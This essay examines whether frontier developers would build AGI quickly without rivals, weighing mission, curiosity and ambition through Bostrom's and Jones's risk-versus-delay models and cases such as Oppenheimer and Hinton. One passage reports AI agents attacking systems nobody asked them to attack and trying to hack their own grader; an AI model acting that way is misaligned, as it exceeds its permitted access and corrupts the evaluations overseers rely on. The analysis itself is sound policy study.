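# Would AGI be built fast without competitors? Mission, curiosity and ambition as motives

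## What it means to remove competition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a system must be at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A handful of companies are trying to build AGI quickly. When asked why they do not go slower, their leaders usually point to their competitors. An alternative explanation is that founders and researchers would hurry even without competitors, because they expect AGI to do great good, want to solve the problem, or want the wealth, power or fame that solving it would bring.

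Whether an agreement among rival developers would slow AGI development depends on why they are moving fast. It ought to slow them if they are racing each other, but it might change little if they would want to move fast anyway. In that case, the signatories would also have less reason to keep the agreement.

### The developers and the usual explanation

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its day. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin counts four leading developers in the United States: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their models are close in capability. That same month, *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the group's capabilities index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 3 December,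 Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 368. The highest-scoring model with weights anyone can download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 337. A Claude model had reached that level 93 days earlier. Raschka compared only public releases, so the actual gap between the companies could be larger or smaller.

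Martin describes the companies as caught in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture but illustrate it with numbers. If neither of two parties races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each party therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

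That 3 reflects an assumption that both parties would prefer a slow world to a fast one if they could get it. Suppose instead that the founders want AGI soon for its own sake, so that the 3 becomes a 1. They still race, but they no longer face a dilemma, because racing together is now better for both than going slowly together. An outside observer sees the same behaviour in either case. The research group AI Impacts similarly points out that although many people are trying to build AI very fast, their incentives are not necessarily those of an arms race.

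Economic models have the same limit. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Past a critical number, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. The reason, Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. But the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first. RAND likewise weighs the advantage of moving first against the risks in its model of the international race. These models can show that rivalry is enough to cause haste, but not that it is necessary.

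The other half of the usual explanation is competition with China. In September 2026 the Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said staying ahead of China was important. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Reuters for both remarks. Anthropic has argued in a policy paper that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted now on chip exports and the copying of American models.

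### Three strengths of the opposing claim

"They would do it anyway" can mean three things. The weakest version is that a company without competitors would keep trying to build AGI. A stronger version is that development would still be fast, say by the standard of AI's recent past. The strongest is that it would be about as fast as it is now.

Most of the evidence supports only the weakest version of the claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. Only the first involves a rival, and the other two would still make a case for continuing without it. But the essay also calls for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities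 advance without stopping, and it accompanied a decision to delay the training of Anthropic's next model. So a person can want AGI, refuse to stop, and still prefer a speed well below today's.

AI development could be much slower than it is now and still be fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. A developer that returned to the earlier rate would be moving at roughly half the later one, but even the earlier rate was fast enough that some people were calling for a pause in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. A company would keep those tools if its rivals disappeared, but it is unclear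 whether it would use them as intensively.

A company's speed may have several causes that are each enough to produce it, which philosophers call overdetermination. If fear of rivals and belief in AGI would each produce the current speed alone, the company could fairly say that competition makes it hurry, yet removing the competition would not slow it down. The causes may instead add up, in which case removing either one would slow the company somewhat. Both possibilities are consistent with a company that is moving fast today.

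### Four ways to take the rivals away

"Without competition" is just as ambiguous. We can imagine a single US developer keeping its present staff, data centres and shareholders but losing its rivals in stages.

The first case is foreign-only removal, in which every foreign rival disappears. Statements about China address only this case. The company would no longer have Moonshot three months behind it, but it would still compete with three American companies for the same customers and researchers, and the prisoner's dilemma does not depend on a rival's nationality.

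If the foreign rivals remained and only the domestic ones were removed, perhaps through a merger or a government order, the company would face somewhat less pressure to hurry, since its nearest competitors would be gone. But the argument that authoritarian states must not build AGI first would still apply. If anything, the company would feel it more strongly as the only American entrant.

In a third case, our company has no existing rivals anywhere, but it still faces competition because somebody could found a new company. OpenAI began this way. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, Sam Altman and Elon Musk co-founded it in large part because they wanted to develop AGI before Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis. A lone developer that remembers this might expect its own position to attract a challenger. Martin reports a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if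 a technology is possible, someone will invent it sooner or later. A company that believes this expects a rival even when none exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also allow for future rivals when they write that the case for racing assumes another actor is racing *or is likely to race in the future*.

In the fourth case, full removal, these potential entrants are gone too, so the company has no rivals anywhere and expects none. Something would have to keep newcomers out, such as a legal monopoly or control over advanced chips, and whoever enforced it would probably want a say in how the company behaved. The case is therefore artificial, but it is the only one of the four in which any remaining speed must come from something other than competition.

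### Four things that "fast" can mean

The first is the pace of research, or how quickly the best model inside the company improves. Even insiders find this hard to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed tracking pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

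Spending on computing power is not the same as research pace, though people often use it as a stand-in. Epoch AI notes that better algorithms let models reach the same capabilities with less computation. Research can therefore speed up on a flat budget. It can also slow down on a rising one. Counting chips alone would not distinguish the two hypothetical developers in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). One practises no pacing and puts 66% of its computing into capabilities work, the research and training that make models able to do more. The other practises pacing and puts 20% there, with 51% going to customers.

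Speed of release is also distinct. A developer may hold a finished model for months, which is why Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. The fourth factor is the time given to safety testing, which trades off only partly against the other three because some testing can run while research continues.

News coverage blurs the difference between slowing development and delaying a release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) has "release" in its title, but Amodei had announced a delay of at least six weeks in training. He also proposed that developers wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Such a rule slows research but need not delay a product.

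The distinction matters because a motive can increase one kind of speed without affecting the others. Someone who wants to know whether a method works has reason to run the experiment soon but no particular reason to sell the result, while someone who wants to cure patients needs the model to reach hospitals and laboratories. Our lone company might release one model a year and test it for six months, which would look like a slowdown from outside even if its research ran at full speed throughout.

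### Mission, curiosity and ambition

The mission motive is wanting AGI soon because of the good it is expected to do. Amodei gives an example in his September essay, where he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Curiosity is wanting to solve a problem for the sake of solving or understanding it. Ambition is wanting wealth, power, fame or achievement for oneself.

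The LessWrong post *Why do some people invest much of their energy trying to discover...* lists about forty plausible reasons for working on AGI, from needing a job to bringing back the dead. Most fit under mission, curiosity or ambition. A few are forms of competition, such as wanting to beat other companies or to have a say when someone else succeeds. These make ambition harder to separate from competition, because some ambitions are positional goals, which a person can reach only by being ahead of others. The post also suggests weighting motives by how much the people who hold them contribute. Wanting to look impressive may be common, but curious people may do more of the important work. That is a conjecture, though a sensible one, since a company's speed depends on founders, researchers and investors who may want different things.

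One person can also have several motives at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that he had agreed with the organisation's original promise to benefit humanity free from the need to generate financial returns. According to Axios, he also acknowledged that his stake in its for-profit arm may be worth more than $20 billion. Training a better model serves the mission, answers a scientific question and raises the value of the shares, so one cannot tell from the decision to train it which of these moved him.

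### Why stated motives are weak evidence

We can ask AI companies about their motives, but their answers are hard to use as evidence. Dahlgren, in *From the AI company storybook*, observes that the stories these companies tell serve as pitches to investors and customers, raise staff morale and discourage regulators, and that the people who help to build benign AGI want to be remembered as pioneers. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. Describing itself as public-spirited therefore helps the company, whether or not the description is true.

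The claim that rivals force a company to move fast is also useful to the company, both as an excuse for speed and in lobbying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed rules on copyrighted training material by arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of such a race became American strategy. Even when sincere, remarks about what one would do without rivals, like those Amodei and Hassabis exchanged at Davos, are predictions about a situation the speaker has not been in. Statements from before a company had investors to please probably deserve more trust than later ones, but they are also predictions.

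Conduct is better evidence, especially when it goes against a company's own interests. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use led the Pentagon to blacklist it, while rivals accepted the terms. The refusal was expensive, which suggests that the company means some of what it says, but it concerns how customers use AI and has little to do with how fast anyone builds it. The six-week delay is more relevant. Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build models to work such as alignment and security, which dozens had already joined. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, as Nolan reports, whereas AI stocks had fallen in September after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. Because investors reacted so differently to restraint on the two occasions, it is hard to tell how much, if anything,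 Anthropic sacrificed.

How a developer uses its computing is harder to fake than what it says, provided someone can check. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish how they divide their computing, perhaps every two weeks, and that outside auditors verify the figures, since a company could easily label capabilities work as something else. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes computing allocation among three measures for which the company has released a first snapshot. If a developer kept two-thirds of its computing on capabilities work after its last competitor had gone, that would be better evidence of its motives than any essay. All the figures available so far come from companies that still have competitors, so the nearest substitute is the behaviour of earlier projects that had few or no rivals.

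## Mission: the argument that delay costs lives

Someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases has a reason to hurry that does not involve rivals. People are dying of those diseases now, and some of them would live if AGI came a year sooner. The cost of delay is whatever the world loses, in lives and other benefits, for each year that AGI comes later. The argument from it has four steps:

1. AGI would bring very large benefits, above all in medicine.
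2. Each year of delay forfeits some of them for good, because nobody can bring back the people who die in the meantime.
3. Going faster adds little risk.
4. So a benevolent developer should hurry even if it has no rival.

The argument is stronger for a lone developer than for one with competitors. If one of today's American companies stopped work for a year, the others would probably deliver most of the same benefits at nearly the same time. If all competitors were removed, a one-year pause by the remaining company would delay those benefits by a year for everyone.

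### What the developers expect from AGI

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He thinks it could double the human lifespan to about 150, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He argues that a few discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, drive more than half of the progress in biology, that scientists make perhaps one a year, and that many could have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that a large supply of talented researchers, which he expects AI to provide, could make such discoveries ten or more times as often.

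In his November 2026 essay, Amodei adds that he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, so the present race cannot explain his choice, though he wrote this account of it twelve years later.

Other developers have made similar arguments. Altman (2023), in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, wrote that stopping AGI's development forever was neither possible nor desirable because the upside was so great. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reports that Hassabis expects a golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with cures for major diseases and new sources of energy. Hassabis describes the mission as solving intelligence "and then using it to solve everything else".

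Delaying AGI by a year may not forfeit a full year of these benefits. Some of them do not need AGI. More than 3 million researchers already use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a developer could keep improving such tools while it went slowly on general systems. Amodei also points out that animal experiments can take months and human trials often take years, however clever the researcher. This lag does not by itself reduce the harm of delay, since starting a year later would still push the whole schedule back a year. But if a shortage of trials, rather than ideas, is holding up a cure, the trials can go ahead while AGI waits, and patients lose less than a year.

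### How much safety a year must buy

Even if the benefits are as large and urgent as the developers believe, the argument depends on whether going faster adds risk. We can work out how much added risk would be too much.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AGI would prevent all of them, delaying it by a year would mean 62 million more deaths. But suppose AGI also carries some risk of killing everyone, and a year of extra safety work would lower that risk by one percentage point. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that work would save 82 million lives in expectation, more than the 62 million lost to the delay. The break-even reduction in risk is about 0.75 percentage points, because roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If AGI would prevent only a tenth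 of deaths, a year's delay would mean 6.2 million more deaths, and the break-even reduction would fall to 0.075 percentage points.

Counting years of life instead of lives can change the answer, because many of the people who die each year are old. Bostrom takes the average person alive today to have about 40 years left. Suppose AGI cures diseases but does not stop ageing, so that everyone gains ten years. A year's delay would then lose 620 million life-years (62 million people times ten), while extinction would lose 410 billion (8.2 billion people times fifty). The break-even reduction in extinction risk is therefore about 0.15 percentage points, a fifth of the figure from counting lives. If AGI instead gave everyone a thousand years or more, the people who die this year would lose about as much as anyone else, and the figure would go back to 0.75.

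The argument should also count the benefits to people who would survive the delay. If AGI made life twice as good, a one-year delay would mean one more year at the lower standard, a loss of 1% for someone with fifty years ahead at the higher standard. That raises the break-even point in the ten-year example from 0.15 to about 1.15 percentage points. So poverty and ill health may strengthen the case for speed more than deaths do.

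All these figures are small next to the risks that people in the field discuss, but whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much of the risk a year's work would remove. At the 0.75 figure, waiting a year is worthwhile when the risk is above 7.5% if the work would remove a tenth of it, or above 1.5% if the work would remove half. A developer who thinks the risk is only 0.5% should not wait a year even for work that would eliminate it.

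Amodei has changed his mind about how much of the risk a delay would remove. In September 2026 he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work (making models do what their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If each year of delay must cut the risk of everyone's death by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, two years must cut it by 1.5 points. Anyone who puts that risk at 5% and expects the work to halve it expects a cut of 2.5 points, and so should accept the two-year delay.

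### If future generations count

The calculation so far leaves out everyone who has not been born. Bostrom (2003) included them in *Astronomical Waste*, assuming that our local supercluster of galaxies contains 10 trillion stars and that 10 billion people could live around each. On those numbers, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the supercluster, which seems an overwhelming reason to hurry.

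Bostrom drew the opposite lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of what the future could hold, whereas extinction loses all of it. He concluded that, for someone who wants to maximise total well-being, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1% of a billion years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about a ten-millionth of a percentage point, which almost any useful safety work would do.

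He also noted that the answer changes for people who care mainly about those alive today. They want humanity to survive, but they also want today's people to live long enough to benefit, so they should put more weight on speed. Two founders may both be sincere about the mission, but the one who talks about patients dying this year has much more reason to hurry than the one who talks about humanity's long future.

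### If only people now alive count

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom works out how developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would affect the life expectancy of people alive today. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

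These thresholds depend heavily on how one adds up lives. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability can also stand for the expected share of people who die at launch. The same arithmetic would therefore make it acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

A developer usually has a third option, which is to launch later. Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at a fixed rate. The best waiting time is

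*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the risk if launch happened today, *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, because a constant annual death rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years. But only about 0.75% of people now die each year. The rate for people now alive will rise as they age, so 2.5% may be reasonable over a lifetime, but it overstates the deaths from a short delay about threefold. The table compares the waits given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives at 0.75%.

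| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 10% of the risk a year: Bostrom's wait | Same, with 0.75% dying a year | Safety work removes 50% a year: Bostrom's wait | Same, with 0.75% dying a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 2 weeks |
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

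The longest waits in the recalculated columns are somewhat too long, because people would age during them. A developer who puts the risk at 20% and expects slow progress on safety would still wait for years. At a risk of 1%, the correction makes almost no difference, and hurrying is right with or without it. Bostrom's other adjustments also change the results. Discounting future years by 3% annually, for example, lengthens the table's eight-month wait to 2.6 years.

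### Fast research, slow launch

The part of the paper most relevant to a lone developer is its advice on research pace, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He divides the future into a period before AGI exists and a period when it exists but nobody has deployed it widely. He expects safety work to go much faster in the second, because researchers can study the real system. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away by default, and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then. Once AGI exists, safety work removes risk at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for the next year. If the risk starts at 20% and the developer can choose its own research speed, the best plan is to reach AGI at once and then wait 1.3 years before launch.

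The claim that people will die because of delay is a real argument for fast capabilities work, even without a competitor. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, relayed the argument in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, and summarized it as the view that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

The plan works only if a finished AGI is safe to keep before it is launched. Amodei's September essay gives a reason to doubt this. It describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. A more capable swarm could do great damage before anyone decided to launch it.

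The plan also requires the developer to stop when the time comes. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compares OpenAI's 2023 promises to those of an oil company that carries on as usual but intends to do an amazing job on the climate later. He worries that such a company will wait for a final proof of danger that never comes. A developer without rivals would have one less excuse for not stopping, but it could still misjudge when to stop.

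Häggström objects more broadly in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes in his preface that he has left out important factors, including the interests of future generations, and he concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A reply in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the focus on existing people as one component of a more complex ethics. A developer who gave even modest weight to future generations would probably wait longer than the table suggests.

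### Wealth justifies less risk than longer life

Developers promise abundance as well as cures, and the two do not justify the same risks. The Stanford economist Jones (2023) shows why in *The A.I. Dilemma*. He supposes that each year society uses AI raises consumption by 10% but also carries a 1% chance of ending humanity, and he asks how long society should keep using it.

The answer depends on what a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is typically valued at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. In Jones's model, society should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10% / 1% = 10.

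How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three total risk of extinction. With a more cautious assumption (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), it should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk is 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the acceptable total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when the ratio reaches 10% / 2% = 5. Today's ratio is already 6, so society should not use AI at all, even with log utility.

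The result changes if AI also lengthens life, because extra wealth brings less and less benefit, while years of life gained are in the same units as years lost to extinction. Jones finds that if AI lowers mortality, even cautious people can accept large risks. The mission argument for taking risks therefore depends heavily on medicine. Someone who wants AGI mainly to make people richer has much less reason to take them, at least in countries that are already rich.

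Jones's simple model is about how far to go with AI. It is of little use for deciding how fast, because waiting never makes AI safer in the model. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, and with the error corrected, some pause was best in certain cases. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk.

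### Would waiting make the final jump more dangerous?

Altman's 2023 essay makes a different argument for speed, that hurrying makes AGI safer. He distinguishes how soon AGI arrives from the speed of takeoff, its later development into something far more powerful. He writes that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. Because chips keep improving and accumulating, the developer of a late AGI could run the first version on a huge stock of spare computing power, usually called a compute overhang, and capabilities might jump within a short time. If AGI comes early, the overhang is smaller, so progress should be more gradual and people would have time to learn from each system.

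Hadshar and Lintz argue in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that a ban on large training runs would add directly to the overhang, and that a month during takeoff is worth more for safety than a month before it. But they acknowledge that building AGI later might also bring safety gains, and that these could be larger. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related argument against slowing down, that safety work is probably best done just before someone builds the dangerous system.

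The obvious objection is Altman's own conduct. A company that believes a large stock of chips is dangerous should not try to enlarge it. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* made this point, and its author later commented that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. The argument may still be right even if Altman does not act on it.

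The overhang argument is weaker for a lone developer, however. Chips accumulate largely because AI companies pay for them, and a company with no rivals could buy fewer. It could not easily get rid of the chips it already had, though. If it moved them from research to customers, as Dean and Larsen's pacing developer does, it could move them back within days. So the overhang matters most for a sudden pause by a company that already owns many chips, and less for one that slows its research and its purchases together. In either case, the overhang changes a number in the earlier calculation. If a year's safety work would cut the risk by two percentage points but a larger stock of chips would add half a point, the delay would still cut the risk by 1.5 points.

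### AI as a defence against other dangers

AGI might protect people from more than disease. Bostrom writes that superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, and that a pause would prolong the time the world faces these threats without it. Amodei makes a similar point about AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He thinks good AI will be among the best defences against it.

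Part of this argument no longer applies if all the rivals are removed, because no other company is building careless AI, though criminals could still misuse the lone developer's models. The remaining dangers have to be large to justify much haste. Suppose, for illustration, that threats other than AI have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, and that AGI would eliminate all of that risk. A year's delay would then add 0.1 percentage points of risk, raising the break-even figure from 0.75 to 0.85. Someone who thought a catastrophic pandemic likely within the decade would get a much higher figure and would have good reason to hurry, though perhaps also to build defences against pandemics first.

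### If AI successors are good in themselves

A few people want AGI soon for reasons that do not depend on it helping humans. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk on AI succession that AI will inevitably take over from humanity and that we should prepare for this instead of fearing it. Some self-described effective accelerationists likewise welcome the spread of intelligence through the universe, whether or not it is human. On this view, human extinction is not the worst outcome, so the main reason for caution seems to disappear.

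Even if AI is going to succeed us, some case for caution remains, because the successors might not be worth having. They might feel nothing, or suffer, or pursue something pointless for billions of years. If the value lies in what they go on to do, the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* applies to them as much as to us, and a small improvement in the odds of getting good successors is worth an enormous delay. If succession is inevitable, we also lose little by taking longer over it. The prospect of AI successors is a reason to hurry only for someone who thinks nearly any successor would do, or who wants to see the succession in their own lifetime.

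### Slower development might bring the benefits sooner

So far we have assumed that delaying AGI by a year delays its benefits. Rao (2026) disputes this in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, arguing from the side of people who want AI quickly. His slogan is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI."

Haste could also delay the benefits of AI by causing an accident. Amodei's 2024 essay mentions nuclear power as a technology that worked but whose impact was greatly reduced by regulation or misplaced fear. If a serious AI accident led governments to restrict medical uses of AI for ten years, lowering the chance of such an accident by ten percentage points would save one year of benefits in expectation. A one-year slowdown that achieved this would make up for the delay, even without counting any reduction in extinction risk. Hospitals and regulators also need time to adopt new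 treatments, so patients may gain little from models that improve faster than anyone can use them. It is hard to say how often haste leads to such setbacks, and a well-run company might avoid them at full speed. But anyone who cares about when patients get treatment, rather than when the model finishes training, has to take the possibility seriously.

### Who would still hurry

Without rivals, then, people motivated by the mission would build AGI fast if they believed that the risk was low, roughly 1% or less, or that extra time would do little to reduce it. Those who think the risk is 10% or 20% and that safety work can reduce it should still want AGI within their lifetimes, but a delay of several years would serve the mission better. Amodei's call for pacing fits this pattern.

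The people in charge may not be typical, though. Those who think AGI is very dangerous are less likely to found a company to build it, and founders have reasons to keep their estimates of the danger low. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones says that entrepreneurs who design AI may also be more willing to gamble than the average person. Even without competitors, such a founder might sincerely believe in hurrying, based on a judgement of the risk that most of the people exposed to it would reject.

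A lone developer might also wait too long. Bostrom compares launching AGI to getting into cold water, where a swimmer who intends to go in keeps putting it off for another minute. He writes that competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but a single dominant developer could keep putting off the launch. A developer who believed that each year of delay meant 62 million deaths would find it harder to keep waiting, so the mission motive might be what kept such a project moving.

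## Curiosity: the pull of a solvable problem

Curiosity might move even people who expect AGI to do harm, whereas the mission argument works only on those who expect it to do good. On this view, researchers build whatever they find possible and interesting, and leave the consequences for later. If so, removing a developer's rivals would not weaken this motive, because a puzzle is just as interesting to someone working on it alone. But curiosity could persist without making anyone hurry.

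### The "technically sweet" remark

The best-known statement of the claim comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs. In April 1954, he testified at a US government hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. He said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said this was how it had gone with the atomic bomb, and that he did not think anybody had opposed making it.

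He was testifying, though, about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, and explaining why he had changed his mind. In late 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, he had chaired a committee of scientists that advised against developing it. In the extracts in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he agrees that an annex he signed said such a bomb should never be produced, but adds that the committee had not meant its opposition to be permanent. By early 1951, physicists had found a design that looked likely to work. Oppenheimer told the board he could hardly imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it had learned by 1951.

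This change of mind is better evidence than the famous phrase. The Soviet Union already had an atomic bomb in 1949, so the arrival of a rival cannot explain why the scientists' objections softened afterwards. The new design might explain the change, but it would also work for Soviet physicists, so the discovery that made the hydrogen bomb interesting also made a Soviet one more likely. The Korean War had begun in the meantime, and a man defending his loyalty had good reason to present his earlier opposition as a technical judgement.

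*In any light*, Galison and Bernstein's history of the scientists' part in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, begins with a remark from the period that if the bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it, only delay it. Oppenheimer's phrase is about whether people will build something, not how soon.

### Hinton's version

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, said something similar in 2015. At a Royal Society meeting in London, he told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He worked for Google at the time and could easily have mentioned competitors or the diseases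 AI might cure. His answer was also unflattering to him, which makes it more believable than most of what AI researchers say about their motives.

According to *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, the *New York Times* report on Hinton's 2023 departure from Google, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, but he no longer does.

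In 2015 Hinton expected AI no sooner than 2070. By June 2026 he thought it would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime, and he put the chance that it would cause human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20% (Fortune, 2026). His curiosity outweighed the danger while it seemed half a century off, but not once it seemed close. He was in his mid-seventies by then and had a long career behind him, so he had far less to give up than a researcher of thirty would.

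### What researchers will give up for interesting work

Economists have looked for the same motive in larger groups of scientists. Scott Stern asked whether scientists accept lower pay for jobs that let them do science, for instance by publishing what they find. Comparing salaries across companies gives a misleading answer, because the companies that allow this may also hire better researchers, who could earn more anywhere. Stern therefore studied biologists who had received several job offers at the end of their postdoctoral training, and compared each person's offers. The offers with more room for science paid less, even when he left out universities, so these biologists were giving up salary for something they valued in the work itself.

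Nobody can infer the same about AI researchers from their choice of job. Frontier developers offer both an absorbing problem and a large salary, so taking the job does not show which of the two a researcher would give up. Stern's method would work on AI researchers if enough of them disclosed the offers they had turned down.

In *What Makes Them Tick?*, Sauermann and Cohen (2010) studied whether researchers with different motives produce different amounts, which is closer to the question of speed. They used a US government survey of people with doctorates, limiting their sample to 1,707 who did research or development in private companies. In 2001, these people rated how important seven features of a job were to them, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). In 2003, they reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor over the previous five years, and the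 average was 3.66.

| What people want from a job | Average importance (1 to 4) | Link with patent applications, other things equal |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | 3.75 | Positive (measured together with independence) |
| Independence | 3.56 | Positive (measured together with challenge) |
| Salary | 3.49 | Positive |
| Opportunities for advancement | 3.42 | None detectable |
| Job security | 3.40 | None detectable overall, negative in research |
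| Responsibility | 3.35 | Negative |
| Contribution to society | 3.25 | None detectable |

Intellectual challenge ranked first, and contribution to society, the closest item on the list to the mission motive, ranked last. People who scored one standard deviation higher on challenge and independence had 19% more patent applications, or about 0.7 more over five years. People who scored one standard deviation higher on salary had 15.9% more. So people who care about the problem seem to get more done, and so do people who care about money, by nearly as much.

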